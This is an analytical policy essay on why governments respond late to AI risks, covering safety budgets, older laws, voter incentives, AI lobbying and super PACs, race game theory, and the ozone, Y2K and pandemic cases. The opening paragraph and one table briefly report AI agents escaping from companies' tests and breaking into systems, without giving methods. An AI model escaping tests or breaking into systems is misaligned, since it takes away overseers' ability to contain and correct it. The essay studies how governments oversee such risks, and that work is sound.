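Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month over the tests from which their agents had escaped. The investigations would be the first serious test of the powers the Commission gained in August. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, the strongest law on the subject does not apply to the best-known loss of control so far.

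### How much money do governments spend?

Official budgets also give a rough measure of priority. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. That year it also provided about $1 billion for the agency that develops drugs and vaccines against pandemics and biological attacks, $825 million to buy such products, and $980 million to stockpile medical supplies. Those three amounts total $2.8 billion, about 280 times the institute's maximum.

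Britain spends more on AI safety, and the gap between that and its climate funding is smaller. Its AI Security Institute has received about £66 million a year. The government has pledged £11.6 billion over five years to help poorer countries with climate change, or £2.3 billion a year, which is about 35 times as much.

These ratios exaggerate the neglect, because a stockpile of vaccines costs far more than a team of people who test software, and AI companies fund a good deal of safety research. A government could spend one percent as much on AI safety as on pandemics and still spend enough. But AI researchers' salaries are so high that $10 million doesn't pay for many of them, and an institute that can't hire them has to rely on what the companies tell it.

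*Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) argues that governments are morally at fault for building treaties, disclosure rules and a scientific panel for climate change but almost nothing for AI, because that was "the path of least resistance". Chatonsky, who invests in Australian AI companies, overstates a real contrast. He writes that there is no mandatory safety testing, but the EU has required it for the largest models since 2025. He also calls for an AI version of the UN's climate panel, but the General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI ten months earlier, with a remit that excludes military uses. The climate panel published its first report in 1990, and it took another 25 years to lead to the Paris Agreement.

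### Doesn't existing law already apply?

A sceptic could object that counting only AI laws makes governments look more negligent than they are, because older laws already cover some of the same harms. Murder is illegal whatever the weapon, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, an argument Russia used in Geneva. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, American law has made hacking a crime since the 1980s, and people can sue a company whose carelessness injures them.

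In 1978, two years after Weizenbaum's book, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required a special court's approval for many wiretaps aimed at spies and foreign agents. Congress was responding to earlier abuses, not to AI, but the law limited the telephone tapping Weizenbaum feared. If it counts as an answer to his warning, the gap between warning and policy on surveillance shrinks from 43 years to two.

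The export controls of June 2026 also support the objection, since officials used a 2018 law to take two of the world's most powerful models offline within hours. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this created a licensing system in practice. Yet the legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control such use. One of the rules the order cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with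 staff in Canada, sued. Companies have little idea what safety measures they need when officials can stretch a power this far one month and drop it the next.

Older laws also tend to require a guilty person. American hacking law punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and it is hard to say who intended the attack on Hugging Face. A civil suit can succeed without intent, but only after somebody has been harmed. Lawsuits are acceptable for fraud, where courts can compensate the victims and deter the next offender, but they are a poor way to deal with a pandemic that would bankrupt any company responsible for it, and they are useless against extinction.

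The objection is strongest for surveillance and ordinary crime, where the harm comes in many separate cases. It is fairly strong for weapons too, but the laws of war were written for human commanders, and most governments in Geneva thought those laws needed additions. For jobs, existing law entitles workers to notice and unemployment pay, but it was never meant for the loss of whole occupations.

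### The gaps in years

The gap between a warning and the policy response depends as much on the starting date as on the law. No government could have done much in 1960 about Wiener's warning of a loss of control. Counting from 2014, when Hawking and his co-authors took the argument to a mass audience, cuts the gap from 65 years to 11. Three of the rows below depend on the same European law, which the Commission has had the power to enforce for only four months. The third column gives the year each rule began to apply.

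| Danger | First prominent warning | First AI-specific rule still in force | Gap | Enforcement in December 2026 | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2012 | None | 14 years so far | None | All military use |
| Hacking | 2018 | EU AI Act, 2025 | 7 years | Fines possible since August | Smaller models; perhaps tests before release |
| Pathogens | 2022 | EU AI Act, 2025 | 3 years | Fines possible since August | DNA orders |
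| Mass unemployment | 1949 | None, beyond a question on a New York form | 77 years so far | None | Lost income |
| Surveillance | 1976 | San Francisco's police ban, 2019 | 43 years | Local; EU-wide bans with fines | Intelligence agencies; data that US agencies buy |
| Extinction and loss of control | 1960 (or 2014) | EU AI Act, 2025 | 65 years (or 11) | Fines possible since August; California can also sue | Perhaps tests before release; no binding US federal rule |

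## Why do governments act late on known risks?

Researchers have several explanations for why years or decades can pass between a warning and a law. Voters may give politicians no credit for preventing a disaster. Companies that would have to pay for a rule may block it. Companies and states may also fear that a rival will win if they slow down. These explanations all treat delay as a failure, but a government may sometimes be right to wait until it knows more.

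### Do voters reward prevention?

Bazerman thought that leaders get no credit for preventing a disaster. If he was right, a politician who wants to be re-elected may do better to wait for a flood and then send help.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this idea on American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They combined election results from nearly all 3,141 counties with records of federal spending and natural disaster damage. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. Because counties differ in many ways besides federal money, they compared each county with itself over time and controlled for anything that affected the whole country in a given election.

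Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. If the government raised relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person in the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal government also spent far more on relief, an average of $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million on preparedness.

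Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending. A 1 percent increase in spending over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million, and damage in the next term was 0.105 percent lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the saving was $49.4 million, or about $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences keep working after that term, though they wear out. If they lose 6 percent of their value a year and future savings are discounted by 4 percent a year, the total saving is about $15 per dollar.

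The $15 figure is imprecise. Given the study's margin of error, each dollar could save from about $1.60 to $13 in the first term. The figure is also an average for the projects that officials chose, which were probably the most urgent, so the next project would save less.

The voting result may reflect a liking for direct payments rather than a preference for cure over prevention. Voters rewarded relief only when it was paid to individuals, and gave no credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is collective too, which may be why voters didn't reward it.

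County results can't show what voters wanted or knew. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 Americans directly. Sixty-nine percent would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent would do the opposite. Majorities chose prevention even among Republicans and people with little trust in government. Respondents also preferred hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. Prevention is easy to favour in a survey, but real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

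Both results could be right if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it, since reporters cover rescues but not levees that held. Politicians may also misread the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor) found that Americans were equally interested in preparedness and relief, while state legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief. *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?* (Hartmann) asked people in rural Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates. They favoured relief, apparently because they doubted that preparedness would work. When it did work, they valued it about as much as relief.

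This explanation fits AI fairly well. Large majorities of Americans want stricter rules, but few rank AI among their main concerns, so politicians have little to gain by acting or to lose by waiting. But if elections were the main obstacle, governments that don't face competitive elections should act sooner. China's government faces no such elections, yet its early rules for generative AI dealt mainly with content rather than loss of control.

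### Organized interests

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and save 330 million people $30 each. The public would gain almost $10 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to defend a rule that saves them $30.

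AI companies lobby heavily. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Meta spent about $24 million across all issues. These reports don't show how much a company spent on each issue, or whether it was asking for a rule or opposing one. But documents that TIME published in 2023 show that OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk" under the AI Act. The text that the European Parliament approved did not put them in that category, though it gave their developers other duties.

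Campaign money is easier to trace. A *super PAC* is an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, started in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. According to NOTUS, the group said it and its affiliates, including non-profits, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) found $50.8 million in official filings, which didn't include the non-profits.

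Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money went towards elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The table shows some of the uncertain races, using figures from Stan and from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

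| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout won the primary, then lost |
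| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques won the primary, then lost |

Bores's defeat looked like a warning to other legislators because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them (Fortune, 2026).

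Success rates are a poor measure of either side's influence, because super PACs also spend on candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Its advertisements often avoided the subject of AI, as The Texas Tribune (2026) found in Texas, so a victory doesn't mean that voters liked its policies. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

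The midterms are therefore evidence against the idea that AI companies can buy elections. The companies may still influence laws, because stopping a bill takes much less than winning an election. For example, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047, and the governor's veto was enough to stop it. A better test of industry influence is whether rules also stall where no strong industry opposes them. In Geneva, it was mainly the United States and Russia, not weapons companies, that openly weakened the plan for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

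### The race

Even a company that wants to be careful may fear that a less careful rival will overtake it. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to race ahead or to slow down and test their models properly. The first number in each cell of the table is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
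| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. B faces the same payoffs, so each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A and B could equally be the United States and China.

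The payoffs change if the danger is shared. Suppose one company racing is enough to risk a disaster that would hurt both, and this risk lowers each company's payoff by 2 points whenever either or both of them race.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now A should slow down if B does, since 3 is better than 2. But if B races, the danger is there anyway, and A should race too, since 0 is better than −1. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, on average, and racing is worth 2*p*. Slowing down is better if *p* is more than one half. Two companies that both understand the danger may still race because neither trusts the other to slow down.

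An agreement that both sides can verify helps in either situation. If the danger is shared, inspections can give each side enough confidence to slow down. In the original prisoner's dilemma, knowing that B has slowed down gives A no reason to do the same. But if B would quickly detect cheating and start racing again, A can't expect to keep its 4 for long, so the choice is between 3 for both and 2 for both.

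The history of arms control suggests that verification matters. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme for years after joining it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors checking an AI agreement could find a large data centre fairly easily, but they would also need to know what its chips were computing.

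More information can sometimes increase the danger, though. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can go faster by neglecting safety. They found that the danger could rise when teams knew more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. To avoid this, inspectors would have to confirm that a team is keeping to the rules without revealing to its rivals how close it is to winning.

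Coxon's account of Anthropic and Vance's remarks about China suggest that companies and politicians do believe they are in a race, but their belief doesn't prove that the rival is close. In the late 1950s many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. The fear of losing is also a convenient argument for a company that doesn't want regulation anyway.

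Some companies and governments haven't acted as the theory predicts. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 although OpenAI was close behind, and the European Union and California passed laws without waiting for China. Every company that wants to sell in a large market has to follow its laws, so none falls behind by complying. Competition between companies is therefore a reason for a government to regulate, even though competition between countries is a reason to hold back.

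### The case for waiting

A government may understand a warning and still delay. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and forecasts of mass unemployment have been wrong for over seventy years. People who accept that a danger is real still disagree about the remedy. Even if a rule looks worthwhile, waiting can be better when the evidence is improving quickly.

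Waiting to act on a known risk can be the better policy, even if it sometimes allows damage that acting earlier would have prevented. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new kind of AI system will cause $60 billion of damage, and that a rule costing $10 billion would prevent it. Adopting the rule today is worth 0.2 × $60 billion − $10 billion, or $2 billion on average. Suppose also that a year of research would settle whether the danger is real, and that if it is, $15 billion of the damage would happen during that year. A government that waits pays for the rule only if it is needed, and then prevents the remaining $45 billion of damage. Waiting is therefore worth 0.2 × ($45 billion − $10 billion), or $7 billion on average, but it also carries a 20 percent chance of $15 billion of damage, followed by public anger and an inquiry.

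Early rules can also be badly aimed. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament didn't raise the limit until 1896, after the modern car had arrived. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had detailed rules for other AI systems but none specifically for general-purpose models, which soon caused the most concern. Legislators had to add rules for these models while negotiating the bill, so the law would have lacked them if the draft had passed immediately.

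A mistaken rule also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. If a licensing system delays a model that would have helped find a new drug, some patients die who might have lived. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so a rule meant to restrain the leading AI companies may protect them from competition. Rules are also hard to repeal once officials and companies have built their work around them.

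For these reasons, delay is often reasonable, but only if governments learn enough in time. In the example, waiting is the better choice only if the answer comes in time to prevent at least $20 billion of the damage. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, and that by the time people know them, too much depends on it. For extinction risks, conclusive evidence might come only with the disaster itself.

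Governments sometimes act early and relax the rules later. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safe.

A government that delays action for good reasons should meanwhile fund research and collect data. Britain, for example, funds its AI Security Institute. In the United States, by contrast, Congress has not required companies to report AI-related layoffs, and President Trump ended the requirement that developers share their safety test results.

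### Ozone, the year 2000 and pandemics

Governments have acted on some warnings in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. They later agreed to stop production almost completely, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

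At first the chemical industry behaved as Olson would predict. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, fought regulation for years. In 1986 it began to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so a country could gain little by leaving the cuts to others. The incentive to cheat was already weak, since American officials estimated that the United States would benefit from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, mainly because fewer people would get skin cancer.

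Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. The decisive measurements came only around that time. The hole had made the danger visible, which helped open a policy window.

The year 2000 problem came from programs that stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about it in print in 1971, but most organizations did little until the mid-1990s. Repairs then cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. The failures that followed were mostly minor, although a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women results that wrongly put them at low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

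Some critics think much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, because countries such as Italy, which prepared less, also had few problems. They may be partly right, but the case still shows how organizations can act on a warning. Everyone knew the date. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail, so managers saw the problem before it did any damage. A bank that fixed its own systems protected itself whatever its competitors did, and consultants had an incentive to publicize the danger because they sold the repairs.

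Governments did worse at preparing for pandemics. After outbreaks of SARS and bird flu, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion in November 2005 to prepare for pandemic influenza. Officials built up a stockpile of masks, handed out about 85 million of them during the 2009 flu pandemic, and mostly didn't replace them. In September 2019 an independent board set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared within months. Part of the problem was uncertainty about which disease would cause the next pandemic. Britain had planned carefully, but mainly for influenza.

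| | Ozone | Year 2000 | Pandemics | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Affordable substitutes | Known repairs, at high cost | Known, but needs constant upkeep | Mostly unknown |
| Who had to act | A few producers, under a treaty | Most organizations with computers | Every government | A few companies and governments |
| Fixed deadline | No | Yes | No | No |
| Harm visible beforehand | Hole over Antarctica | Failed tests | Earlier outbreaks, often abroad | Break-ins by AI agents |
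| Benefit from acting alone | High | High | High | Low if rivals keep racing |

Three cases are too few to prove a general rule, but they eliminate some explanations. Early action doesn't require a deadline, which ozone lacked, or a small group of producers, which the year 2000 problem lacked. In both cases, people could see the harm in advance, and those who acted alone still benefited. Governments would also have benefited from acting alone against pandemics, so a competitive race can't explain why they prepared so poorly.

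Pandemic preparedness differs because the work never ends. Programmers repaired a system once, but a government has to replace expired masks every few years even when there is no pandemic, and that kind of spending earned presidents no votes. Fear also fades, though not everywhere. Taiwan reorganized its disease control after SARS killed dozens of people there in 2003, and it was still ready 17 years later.

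The risk of losing control of AI resembles the ozone problem in that only a few companies build the most advanced models. But nobody has a safe substitute for these models that does the same work, and anyone who slowed down alone could fall behind competitors.

Screening DNA orders is much more like replacing CFCs. Screening is cheap, relatively few companies would have to do it, and those that already do would gain from a law that made their competitors screen too. A country that required it would not fall behind in AI. Experts broadly support screening, so uncertainty is a poor excuse for delay. But no known attack has used mail-order DNA, and a politician who prevented the first one would probably get no credit.
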